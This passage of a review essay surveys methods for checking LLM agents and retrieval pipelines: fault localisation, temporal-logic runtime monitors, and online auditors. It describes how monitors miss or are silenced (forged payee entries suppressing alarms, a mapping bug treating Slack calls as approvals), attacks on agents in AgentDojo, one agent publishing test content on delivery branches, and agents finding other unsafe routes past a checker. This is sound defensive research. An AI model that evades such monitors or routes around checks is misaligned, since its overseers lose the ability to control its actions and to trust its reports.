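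The later escape rates are also too high, because they count wrong figures that had already disappeared from the text. The third gate's detection rate of 10.7% is a share of all 346 errors, but only 24.6% of those errors were still in the writer's text, so the gate caught up to 43% of the wrong figures still there. The same calculation gives 78% for the first gate and 74% for the second. Detection gets worse at later gates, but the claim that 89.3% of errors cannot be recovered at the last handoff is wrong.

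Checks that look quite different can also fail together. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes a pipeline that compared two catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. It computed seven counts in two ways, once in Python from the source files and once by querying a database, and stopped if the results disagreed. The two methods agreed on all seven counts, but three were wrong. The worst error was in the number of objects whose status differed between the catalogues, which the pipeline gave as 932 instead of about 220. Both methods had imported the same list of status codes, which treated a spacecraft's docking as evidence that it was still in orbit. Rovai then asked three language models to write independent checks for this count, and 72 of the 75 checks repeated the mistake.

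Using several different verifiers still helps, though less than multiplying their individual miss rates would suggest. In a simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), four verifiers with independently chosen blind spots together missed 40% of the errors in the region where the original verifier was weak, whereas multiplying their miss rates gives 24%.

### Other tests of placement

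A fair test of when to check would give early and late checks the same reference values, the same ability to send work back and the same budget. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Kurni, 2026) matches budgets by comparing verification rules at equal expected check rates, whereas the snowball experiment compared three gates with one end check. A fair test would also include errors that start at every stage, including some that the agents made on their own. Repeated runs would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

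*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test. It compares 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding models on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points, averaged over the models.

| Type of check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
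|---|---|---|
| Reminders during the run, agent checks itself | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Agent checks itself at or near the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Separate critic at the end, agent then revises | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The critic did best overall, although it looked at the work last. It could run its own tests but could not edit anything, so it returned its findings to the agent, which made the repairs. In one task, the agent wrote a search pattern for log files and declared it finished. The critic tested it on a line in which the date came before the network address, the pattern failed, and the agent fixed it. A check at the end can be useful if the agent can act on the findings.

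The critic was a separate model, while the reminders asked the agent to check itself, so this doesn't show that late checks are better than early ones. Zhang and colleagues did not test a critic during the run. Their closest test of timing alone made the same two requests either when the agent tried to finish or earlier, with time left for repairs. The earlier request did better in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.4 points. With so few tasks, this is modest support for earlier checking, and the effect is much smaller than in the snowball experiment.

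Checking at every step may add little. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a verifier scored several candidate actions at each step of a coding agent's run. The share of solved tasks rose only from 75.5% to about 76%, while the cost more than doubled.

A check can cause a model to fail a task it would otherwise have passed. In one task that Zhang and colleagues used, a request to recheck a deployment led Kimi K2.7 Code to publish test content on the branches it was supposed to deliver. The model left the content there and failed the task, which it had passed without the request.

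## Finding the faulty stage in retrieval-augmented pipelines

A pipeline that looks up documents before answering is easier to investigate than a coding agent, because every question goes through the same few stages. The evidence for the right answer is also text, so an investigator can follow it from stage to stage and see where it disappears.

### Following one passage through the pipeline

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a retrieval-augmented pipeline for financial, legal and medical documents. One question was whether H. Price or G. Torres had received the longer prison sentence. The correct answer was Price, who received eight years to Torres's four. The pipeline answered Torres and added that its context did not mention Price's sentence.

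*Chunking* cuts the documents into short passages, or chunks. *Retrieval* finds the eight chunks most similar to the question, and *reranking* uses a second model to order them and keep the best five. *Packing* copies those five chunks into the prompt, and *generation* writes the answer.

| Stage | Check | Reference data | Result for Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Does a chunk state the sentence and make clear whose it is? | The passage that answers the question | Pass |
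| Retrieval | Is that chunk among the eight results? | The chunk's identity | Pass |
| Reranking | Is it among the five kept? | The chunk's identity and both lists | Fail |
| Packing | Is its text in the prompt? | The exact prompt | Nothing left to pack |
| Generation | Does the answer use it correctly? | The prompt and the correct answer | The model never saw it |

The reranker is at fault because it ranked the chunk about Price too low. The generator is also partly at fault because it named a winner despite detecting that one of the two sentences was missing.

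The checks are harder than they look in the table. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) ran 500 questions through a small pipeline with different settings. With chunks of 80 tokens, 23 of the 500 answers were lost before any search began, mostly because the software discarded very short leftover pieces. With chunks of 140 tokens, only 3 were lost. A chunk can also keep the right words and still be hard to find. In an example from Leung and colleagues, the sentence that explained why the Philippines has so many typhoons said only "the country", and the retriever missed it.

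To check retrieval, Muthyam looks for the source paragraph by its identity, since a short answer such as "South" can appear in many unrelated chunks. To check packing, he searches the prompt for the answer text. In one test with deliberately corrupted results, the answer appeared in 60.8% of prompts, although the retriever had found the right paragraph for only 59.2% of questions. So in at least eight prompts the match came from another paragraph, which may not have supported the answer.

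The packing check can also blame the wrong stage. When the retriever returned only two chunks, it found the right paragraph for 72.6% of questions, but the answer reached the prompt for only 69.9%. Two chunks have at most 280 tokens and the prompt had room for about 452, so both fit. The retriever must have returned a part of the right paragraph that did not contain the answer.

When Muthyam raised the number of retrieved chunks from three to five, the retriever found the right paragraph for more questions (83.4%, up from 77.8%), but the share of exactly correct answers fell from 48.1% to 36.7%. He suggests that the longer context overloaded the generator, a small model, or that the software cut some prompts short. The second explanation is worth checking because the question came after the passages in the prompt and the model accepted only 512 tokens. If the software cut from the end, some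 prompts lost part of the question. A packing check should therefore confirm that the prompt contains the question and instructions as well as the evidence.

### Checks without the correct answer

In live use, nobody has marked the passage that answers the question, so a monitor cannot follow that passage through the stages, but it can compare each stage's input with its output. If a model rewrites the question before the search, a judge can check whether the new version adds a condition that the user never mentioned. Ordinary software can confirm that every selected chunk reached the prompt. A judge can also check whether any chunk the reranker discarded answers the question better than those it kept.

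Chunking is the hardest stage to check live, because the monitor has access only to the chunks that the search returned. If these don't contain the answer, the retriever may have missed it, chunking may have destroyed it, or the documents may never have included it.

The generator is easier to check. A judge can test whether the prompt supports each claim in the answer, and whether information reported as missing is absent from the prompt. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses the second test as a rule, classifying a run as having insufficient context only if the agent reports that information is missing and the context does not contain it. In the Price case the information was missing, so the fault lay in an earlier stage. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which a chatbot told an employee that the documents did not give the number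 of days of parental leave she could take, although the generator had received a passage with the number.

A more general check is to ask a judge whether the context is sufficient to answer the question, but this is a weak predictor of wrong answers. On one benchmark in *Sufficient Context* (2024), three models each correctly answered at least 35% of the questions whose context the judge had rated insufficient, partly because they had learned some of the missing facts in training. The rating also depends on how much inference the judge allows. The method in *Knowing What's Missing* (2025), which accepts reasonable inferences, did well on open-ended questions but poorly on benchmarks that require an explicit statement. Fact-checking systems seem to have trouble with the same judgement. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026), no system in a recent shared competition scored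 above 0.1 on claims with too little evidence or conflicting evidence.

None of these live checks would catch the outdated leave policy.

Naveed and colleagues combine several checks in *RAGLog*, a tool that reads a pipeline's logs and judges every stage without needing a correct answer for comparison. They score it by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of faults found and is 1 for a perfect detector. On 1,500 ordinary runs from five pipelines, RAGLog scored 0.73, compared with 0.58 for Claude Code and 0.52 for Codex, two general coding agents that read the same logs. On runs with planted faults, all three scored between 0.80 and 0.84, so testing with planted faults may make a detector look better than it would be in practice. RAGLog takes about five seconds and costs about half a cent per run, which is fast and cheap enough to check every answer. But it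 learned its decision rule from labelled runs, so somebody has to label runs first.

A faulty stage often does no visible harm. Naveed and colleagues found at least one faulty stage in 37% of the ordinary runs, and more than a third of those runs still gave the correct answer. For example, a chatbot correctly explained what GDPR stands for although the retriever had missed the definition, because the model already knew it. Knowing about the miss is useful to a developer, since the same retriever will fail on questions about company procedures that the model cannot know, but the miss is a poor reason to withhold the answer.

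### How the order of the checks affects the blame

Leung and colleagues automated their diagnosis in a tool called *RAGEC*. It is for use during development, because it needs the correct answer and the document that contains it. A language model picks out the chunks needed for the answer ten times, and RAGEC keeps those picked at least nine times. It then works backwards through the pipeline:

1. If more than half of the needed chunks reached the generator, the fault is in generation. The verdict is the same if no needed chunks exist, because the model should then have declined to answer.
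2. Otherwise, if the reranker dropped a needed chunk that the retriever had found, the fault is in reranking.
3. Otherwise, a model lists the concepts in the question and looks for them in the needed chunks. If fewer than 80% are there, the fault is in chunking.
4. In all remaining cases, the fault is in retrieval.

The researchers compared RAGEC with their own labels for 377 wrong answers. They had chosen the earliest stage that went wrong.

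| Human label | RAGEC: chunking | RAGEC: retrieval | RAGEC: reranking | RAGEC: generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 49 | 13 | 5 | 10 | 77 |
| Retrieval | 24 | 85 | 12 | 40 | 161 |
| Reranking | 6 | 8 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Generation | 4 | 21 | 6 | 62 | 93 |
| **Total** | **83** | **127** | **45** | **122** | **377** |

The humans and RAGEC agreed on 218 answers, or 57.8%. Given how often each assigned errors to each stage, chance alone would produce agreement on about 28%, so agreement corrected for chance is 0.41, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The humans assigned 161 errors to retrieval and 93 to generation, while RAGEC assigned 127 to retrieval and 122 to generation. The largest disagreement is over 40 answers that the humans assigned to retrieval and RAGEC assigned to generation.

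The order of the checks can produce this difference. Suppose an answer needs three chunks, the retriever finds two, and the generator invents the third fact. Two thirds of the evidence arrived, so RAGEC stops at its first check and blames generation. A person looking for the earliest fault blames retrieval. Both are right because the run contains two faults. The same can happen at the second check if the retriever misses one needed chunk and the reranker drops another. The published matrix does not show how many of the disagreements involve two faults, so some may be mistakes.

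*RAGExplorer* (2026) uses the opposite order, checking for missing evidence first and considering generation only if at least 70% of the evidence is among the top-ranked passages. If two of three pieces were present, it would place the fault before generation, unlike RAGEC. If three of four were present, both would place the fault in generation, so the diagnosis depends on the threshold as well as the order.

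Checking the stages from first to last does not guarantee agreement with people who label the earliest fault. When Leung and colleagues tried it, agreement fell to 47.5%, and the method identified none of the chunking errors. A chunk's faults are hard to see without knowing how later stages used it. However, this version also replaced RAGEC's rules with a language model's judgement, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of checking order.

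RAGEC was still good enough to guide repairs. After Leung and colleagues changed the chunking and passed more chunks to the generator, wrong answers on the English questions fell from 832 to 534, but errors assigned to generation rose from 272 to 288. Some of these were probably second faults that missing evidence had hidden, although the longer prompts may have caused others.

### When a bad search spoils the next one

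Some agents search in several rounds, called *hops*, and use what they read in one hop to write the next query. To answer one test question, an agent must name the president of the new country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the country where Satyo Husodo was born. The agent has to find Indonesia, then East Timor, then Francisco Guterres. If the first hop gives the wrong country, the second query will be about the wrong country too, even though the retriever may return the right documents for that query.

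In *Doctor-RAG*, Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) separate two causes of missing evidence. The retriever is at fault if a sensible query returns nothing useful. If faulty reasoning produced the query, they call it *poisoned* and trace the fault to the first such query. Their system keeps everything before the fault and repairs the rest. It fixed 12% to 23% of failed runs, depending on the agent and model, while starting again fixed 7% to 17%. These results don't prove that the system located the fault correctly, because some repairs also fetched more documents or only corrected the format of the answer.

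Researchers can be certain where a fault began only if they insert it themselves. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) take a run that reached the correct answer and corrupt one hop. They then let the same agent continue from that point, so its later searches respond to the fault. The fault's stage and hop are *certified* because the researchers chose them.

In one set of tests, with Claude Haiku 4.5 on three-hop questions, the researchers emptied or replaced the search results or added false or outdated claims. In another, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, they altered a single fact in otherwise relevant documents. They tested four ways of finding the corrupted hop in runs that failed. A coverage rule picks the earliest hop whose results contain too few words of the final answer. A judge reads the trace to identify the hop. The other two methods repeat the search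 at one hop and check whether the answer becomes correct. One leaves the later hops unchanged, and the other has the agent redo them before the check.

| | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty search results: failed runs** | 43 | 36 | 21 |
| Coverage rule | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge | 26% | 25% | 43% |
| Repair one hop, keep the rest | 51% | 25% | 48% |
| **One altered fact: failed runs** | 91 | 51 | 35 |
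| Coverage rule | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge | 43% | 49% | 57% |
| Repair one hop, keep the rest | 88% | 59% | Not tested |
| Repair one hop, redo the rest | 92% | 14% | Not tested |

The coverage rule doesn't help find the faulty hop. The first hop's results rarely contain the final answer even in a run without faults, so the rule nearly always picks hop 1. The judge does little better when the search results are faulty. It was right in 29 of 100 failures, whereas always answering "hop 1" would have been right in 43. The judge and the other three methods also had the correct answer to the question, so none of them could be used on a live pipeline in this form.

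The drop from 92% to 14% in the last row probably comes from the order of the tests. The method starts with hop 1 and stops at the first repair that works. If the altered fact is in hop 2, redoing everything after hop 1 makes the agent repeat the hop 2 search, this time in clean documents. This removes the fault, so the method wrongly identifies hop 1 as the faulty hop. A restart from any point before the fault can succeed, so the method should look for the latest hop from which a restart works. Pothuru and colleagues leave testing the hops in reverse order to future work.

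They also have not yet measured how often a run fails when they resume it without planting a fault. Only about 17% of runs with faulty search results failed. If 5% would have failed anyway, nearly three in ten of the failures would be unrelated to the planted hop, and a method could locate their cause correctly only by luck.

The low failure rate also means that a live alarm at the corrupted hop would mostly have interrupted runs that were going to succeed. Agents recovered from an altered fact in about 70% of cases at the first two hops and 27% at the third. Recovery would probably be harder in a company whose documents were wrong, because in these tests a second search could find the unaltered text. A monitor also cannot rely on tracing the false fact into the answer, since only 60 of the 177 runs that failed after a fact was altered repeated any of the false information. In the others,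 the agent made a different error, such as reporting that it could not find the president's name.

### Good evidence, badly used

If the needed passage is in the prompt and the answer is still wrong, the stage checks can only identify the generator as the faulty stage. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, look for the reason inside the model. They build an *attribution graph*, a map of how information flows from the question and the passages to the answer. Its points represent tokens, and each arrow shows how strongly one token's internal representation contributes to another's. To calculate these contributions, they replace parts of the model with simpler components and hold its attention patterns fixed, so that the contributions can be added up.

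They compared 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B on each of three question sets. Information usually passed through longer chains in the graphs of correct answers than in those of wrong answers, and more of the tokens were connected. The graphs of wrong answers were more fragmented, and a few points dominated the flow.

The wrong answers in this comparison include cases where retrieval failed, so these graphs alone do not show that good evidence was present. For a cleaner test, Guo and colleagues used 667 questions whose context always contained both supporting and distracting passages. When the model answered correctly, its early layers did more to connect the question's words to each other, whereas when it was wrong, they connected the question sooner to answer words from the passages. The researchers interpret this as matching the surface of the text before working out what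 the question means.

They also trained a classifier to recognise wrong answers from the graphs alone. On balanced test sets of 500 answers, its accuracy beat that of the model's own yes-or-no verdict on its answer by an average of 11.53%. They show the accuracies only in a chart and do not say whether the 11.53% is in percentage points. It may be a relative gain, because elsewhere they call a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% a 9% improvement. If the starting accuracy were 60%, a relative gain would raise it to about 67%, while a gain in percentage points would raise it to about 71.5%.

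The model's own verdict is also a weak baseline. Longer prompts and answers change the size and density of a graph, so a classifier that used only their lengths would be a useful control. The paper doesn't report one. Once trained, the detector doesn't need the correct answer and could run live, but only on models whose internals the operator can read.

Guo and colleagues tried to correct the errors by strengthening the model's attention to the question and weakening its early attention to the passages. This raised accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6%, a gain of about 34 questions out of 667. One question asked for the character that a singer played in a film. Before the change, the model stopped at the singer, Tim McGraw; afterward, it went on to name the character, James Canter. The gain supports their explanation, but not strongly, because they appear to have found the pattern and tested the remedy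 on the same questions.

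## Checking a run against formal rules

Some mistakes can be found only by comparing a step with earlier events in the run. For example, a figure in a draft report can have the right format and a plausible size but not come from any document the agent retrieved. *Runtime verification* automates such comparisons by checking the events of a running system against a formally written rule, which can refer to any earlier event.

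### One rule and five events

Suppose an agent is writing a financial report, and no figure may enter the report unless the agent has already retrieved a source that contains it. First, ordinary software turns the trace into events. A retrieval becomes a list of the figures in the document, an edit becomes a list of the figures the agent wrote, and everything else drops out. Somebody then writes the rule in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about order and time:

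□ ∀f ( write(f) → ◆ source(f) )

Here □ means "at every point in the run", ∀f means "for every figure f", and ◆ means "at this point or an earlier one". A *monitor* reads the events one at a time, updates its memory and gives a verdict. For this rule, it has to remember only the figures that have appeared in sources:

| Event | Figures in memory | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent retrieves the annual report, which contains 40.2 and 3.1 | 40.2, 3.1 | No violation |
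| 2. Agent writes 40.2 | 40.2, 3.1 | No violation |
| 3. Agent tries to write 5.7 | 40.2, 3.1 | Violation |
| 4. Agent retrieves a quarterly report, which contains 5.7 | 40.2, 3.1, 5.7 | No new violation |
| 5. Agent writes 5.7 | 40.2, 3.1, 5.7 | This write complies |

Finally, the harness responds to the verdict. It can block the write, ask the agent for a source or just record the violation.

The retrieval at event 4 doesn't excuse event 3, because the source has to come first. Event 5 is less clear. If the harness blocked event 3, the report contains only sourced figures and there is no reason to refuse the new write. But a monitor that treats the whole run as broken after one violation would refuse it anyway. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) therefore separates attempts from effects. A gate checks the current request against the relevant history, while a log keeps the refused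 attempts. Resetting the monitor after each refusal would be a poor substitute, because it would also erase the list of sourced figures.

A monitor can block an action only if the harness holds the action until the check is complete. If the alarm comes after a payment has been sent, for example, it can only prompt a repair.

### Never, eventually and deadlines

A monitor can report a violation with certainty when every possible continuation of the prefix breaks the rule. For a "never" rule, one bad event is enough, because nothing that happens later can undo it. For an "eventually" rule, a violation can be confirmed only when the run ends. If a reviewer must eventually approve the report and hasn't done so after 50 steps, the approval could still come at step 51.

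Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, distinguish four verdicts on a prefix: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, satisfied so far and violated so far. Their system, ContrAgent, turns each rule into a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and a definite next state for each kind of event. A missing approval counts as "violated so far", and ContrAgent blocks only permanent violations, so it reports the missing approval as a failure when the session ends.

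A permanent violation is defined like the point of no return, but for the rule instead of the task. A monitor can calculate whether one has occurred instead of finding out by trial, because the automaton covers all sequences of events, however unlikely.

A deadline makes "eventually" refutable. The rule "approval must follow within five steps of the draft" reads

□ ( draft → ◇≤5 approval )

where ◇≤5 means "now or within the next five steps". The monitor starts a counter at the draft, and if the fifth step passes without approval, the violation is permanent. The alarm for a forgotten approval then always comes five steps after the draft. A shorter deadline gives an earlier alarm, but it also flags agents that would have asked for approval a step later.

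### Where the alarm falls

The same requirement can produce an early or a late alarm, depending on which event the rule refers to. In the website run, where the change of directory failed silently at step 2, four rules would have fired at four different times:

| Rule | First alarm | Steps after the error |
|---|---|---|
| After each change of directory, the agent must be inside the repository | Step 2 | 0 |
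| Every git command must run inside the repository | Step 6 | 4 |
| The agent may add files to git only inside the repository | Step 23 | 21 |
| The finished site must eventually be in the repository | End of the run | At least 21 |

The third rule adds no information beyond git's own error message. The first rule catches the error at its origin, but the harness would have to check the agent's working directory after every change. The rule would also fire whenever the agent had a good reason to go elsewhere, such as to edit the web server's settings.

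The second rule looks like the best choice here. It would rarely raise a false alarm, and it would have fired before the agent wrote any pages. It applies to the first action that relies on the mistaken belief, and that action is often easier to anticipate than the mistake itself.

### Enforcing rules as the model writes

A monitor can also check an action before the model has finished proposing it. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, which does this for tool calls. One of its rules lets a shop's customer-service agent use the tool that shows order details only after the agent has successfully looked up the customer by email, and only if the order belongs to that customer. The trace may not show who owns an order, so Agent-C gets this from the shop's database through read-only functions.

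When the model writes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the recorded trace and translates the trace and the rules into one logical formula. A *solver*, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, then checks whether any continuation would satisfy all the rules. If none would, Agent-C discards the call before it runs. With an openly available model, Agent-C returns to the start of the call and has the model choose again, with a penalty on the rejected choice. Commercial models don't provide the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C prompts them again from the beginning. If repeated attempts fail, Agent-C adds an error message to the conversation, and the model can try something else.

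Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies, using 115 retail and 50 airline tasks.

| Model | Tasks | Runs that followed the rules, without Agent-C | Tasks solved within the rules, without Agent-C | Tasks solved within the rules, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| | Airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
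| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Every run with Agent-C followed the rules, which is expected because the software refuses any call that would break one. The guarantee is weaker for rules that require a later action. If the model stops before taking that action, Agent-C can only end the run in an error state, and the researchers' proof doesn't cover such runs.

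The rise in solved tasks is more interesting, because strict rules could easily have prevented agents from finishing. But a task counted as solved only if the run also followed the rules, so some of the gain for Qwen3-32B may come from runs that would have reached the right result anyway, but by breaking a rule.

With Qwen3-32B, the checks increased the average task time from 333 seconds without restrictions to 480. Tasks averaged 409 seconds with AgentSpec, a simpler rule system, and 494 with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as a judge. The 480 seconds include rewritten calls and any extra conversation, so the solver accounts for only part of the increase.

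### Replaying recorded runs

Agent-C's rules were written for its tasks. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) instead tested five general rules on existing security benchmarks. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, or controlling devices and settings. They replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an established monitor for temporal rules. No agent ran, so the results show when an alarm would have sounded but not how an agent would have reacted.

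On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that do office, banking and travel tasks, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 36 of 123 ordinary runs (29.3%). On STAC, a set of 483 harmful sequences of tool calls, the rules flagged the harmful final step in 71.8% of the sequences.

The temporal part of the rules contributed almost nothing to these results. Each AgentDojo run contains a single user message, at the start, so the user can't approve anything later. The rule "No payment without an earlier approval" then amounts to "no payments", and a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs. These results are partly due to AgentDojo's design. In τ-bench, where a simulated customer talks to the agent throughout, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded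 runs contain an approval before the agent changes anything.

A rule that used the recorded history to flag a transfer only if the payee had never appeared in earlier account data did better than flagging every transfer. It reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 ordinary banking runs, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. Twenty-five runs are very few, but across 700 ordinary runs from many models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and, by design, could not add any.

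In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the general rules first fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7% they first fired at that call, and in 29.9% they never fired. Some of the early alarms may have been coincidental, because a payment that the user had asked for would also set one off. The rules fired in about 20% of the runs in which the attack failed.

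Speed was no obstacle. MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second and used no more than 14 megabytes of memory.

### Mapping events to the rule's terms

Somebody has to decide which parts of a trace count as which events before a monitor can check them. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools by words in their names, and their list of words for approvals included "ack", short for "acknowledge". Those letters also appear in the name of the chat program Slack, so every call that added or removed a Slack user counted as an approval and silenced the rules for the rest of the run. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. The monitor's output had given no sign of the problem, since a silenced rule looks the same as a rule that nobody has broken.

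Reasonable people could also sort the tools differently. Across four versions of the mapping, the detection rate on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and the false alarm rate from 26.0% to 43.9%.

Ferrando gives an exact condition for a good mapping. If two prefixes produce the same events for the monitor, the rule must have the same answer for both. Otherwise, no monitor that receives those events can always be right. In one of his tests, an agent needed approval for each incident before reporting it. When he removed the incident's identity from the events, approval for incident A also let through a report on incident B. When he passed on only the events from the reporting tool, the monitor never received the approvals, so it blocked both legitimate reports.

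Leaving events out can also make old events count as recent. For example, if a rule accepts an approval only from the last six events and the mapping drops routine diagnostics, an approval from ten steps ago can satisfy the rule.

The rule about sourced figures would have similar problems. A source may give a cost as 63,100 million where the agent writes 63.1 billion, and a growth rate the agent calculated correctly won't appear in any source. Both would cause false alarms unless the mapping converted units and recorded calculations as events.

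The events must also be trustworthy. In one test by Kekatos and colleagues, forged entries made unknown payees look familiar and suppressed 94% of the banking alarms. Treating a payee as familiar only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made restored all of those alarms and added no false ones.

### Combining several kinds of rule

Temporal logic is good at expressing the order of events but awkward for judging the text of a message. Ferrando's AgenticRV lets several monitors, each with its own rule language, share one stream of events. He tested it on a simulated agent that responds to computer incidents. One monitor required a recent approval and a recent backup before any repair. The other, written in ordinary code, checked where reports were sent and whether they contained a secret key. The test had 34 requests, six of them unsafe.

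| Active monitors | Unsafe requests that went through | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Temporal monitor | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Report monitor | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Both | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |

Ferrando wrote both the rules and the requests, so the perfect score shows that the monitors work together but doesn't measure how many errors they would catch in practice. Connecting one monitor to a minimal workflow added only about 1.1 milliseconds, not counting the time to evaluate a real rule.

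*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) combines rules about place, time and text. In its main example, an agent obtains protected medical status for an aircraft, plans its route, changes the cargo list and sends the aircraft across the front line. Each call is acceptable by itself. To detect the violation, a monitor must have recorded the medical status, track the aircraft's position and be able to find the ammunition mentioned in the cargo notes. In the paper's simulations, the three kinds of rule together stopped every attack without a false alarm, while any one or two let a substantial share through. When the monitor refused an action, the agent still reached an acceptable outcome in about four out of five cases.

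### Writing the rules

All of these systems depend on somebody knowing what to forbid or require. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on formal checks for agents and identified writing correct rules as the bottleneck. Temporal logic was the most common formal basis, used in 13 of the studies, but only eight checked agents while they ran. The counts are approximate because the researchers found ten more suitable studies when they repeated their search. They rated the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as "very low" in certainty, usually because it came from one or two narrow studies.

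Language models could make formal rules easier to write by translating them from plain language, but the evidence conflicts. On one benchmark in the survey, models preserved the right meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of their translations into a formal planning language. Kamath and colleagues got much better results when Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the τ-bench retail policy into Agent-C's language. With the translated rules, Qwen3-8B solved 42.1% of tasks and broke no rules, the same as with the hand-written ones.

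The tasks differ greatly in difficulty. A planning language has to describe every action and its effects, while an Agent-C rule often concerns only the order of two calls, and the τ-bench policy already states its requirements clearly. The solved-task score would reveal an overly strict translated rule but would hardly reveal a missing one. A person still has to compare the translation with the policy, though that is probably less work than writing the rules from scratch.

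Even good rules may not lead agents to complete tasks safely. Dantas and colleagues describe another study on τ-bench in which a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents had found other unsafe routes. Agent-C's results on the same benchmark are far better, perhaps because it blocks every violation of its rules and has the model choose again immediately. The two studies used different checks, so this explanation is a guess.

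### Errors that break no rule

An agent can follow every rule and still fail its task. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke no rules but failed 19.5% of the retail tasks and 56.5% of the airline tasks. A monitor that used the same rules would have given no warning of these failures.

The gap is also large when the harm depends on a message's meaning. In their replay study, Kekatos and colleagues ran the five general rules on R-Judge, a collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe. Many of the unsafe records involve private information, bad advice or false statements. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, which is little better than flagging at random.

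False beliefs are hard to cover with rules for the same reason. The outdated leave figure would pass the rule about sourced figures, just as it would pass a source check. A rule against expired policies would catch it at the retrieval step, but only if the company recorded expiry dates and someone had anticipated the problem.

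## Auditors that judge a run as it unfolds

A formal rule catches only errors that somebody anticipated. An *online auditor* is a model that looks for errors without such a list. After each step it reads the prefix and either lets the run continue or raises an alarm. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang and colleagues also require it to name the faulty step and the responsible agent:

f(h_k) = continue, or (alarm, j, a) with j ≤ k

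Here h_k is the prefix after step k, j is the step the auditor names, and a is the agent that took step j. The auditor can name a step earlier than the latest one. In the website run, an auditor that first raised an alarm at git's message in step 23 could still name step 2.

### Why methods for failed runs don't fit prefixes

A method that traces a failure back to a step assumes that the run failed, so it always names a step. If it received only step 1 of the website run, where nothing had gone wrong yet, it would have to name step 1. It would do the same at the start of every successful run. More training on the usual data would not help, because collections such as Who&When contain only failed runs and therefore no examples of runs in which an auditor should flag no step.

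Zhang and colleagues tried to demonstrate the mismatch with AgentDebug, a prompt for finding the critical step in a finished run. They added "safe" as a possible answer and ran the prompt on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model scored 9.6 out of 100 with AgentDebug and 21.1 with a prompt written for auditing. This evidence is weak, and less convincing than the logical argument, because they tested AgentDebug only on whole runs, not on prefixes. AgentDebug also raised no alarm on any of the failed maths runs, whereas a method that assumes failure should raise too many.

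The idea of judging unfinished work comes largely from mathematics. A *process reward model* scores each intermediate step of a solution, so faulty reasoning scores low even if the final number is right. PRM800K supplied human labels for training such models, and Math-Shepherd showed how to train them without human labels. ProcessBench, published in 2025, tested whether models could find the earliest error in a solution. A reader can usually check a line of mathematics against the lines above it, but an agent's step may depend on something outside the text, such as the current directory. An auditor of agents should also ignore mistakes that the agent will repair, whereas a false line in a proof is wrong whatever follows.

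### Training AgentForesight

Zhang and colleagues built a collection of 2,272 runs in which teams of agents solved coding problems, maths problems or questions that required searching. The runs are short, averaging 11.5 turns. Of these, 1,158 are good runs that passed three filters: the final answer was right, no tool call was invalid, and GPT-5.4 rated every turn as consistent with its stated goal.

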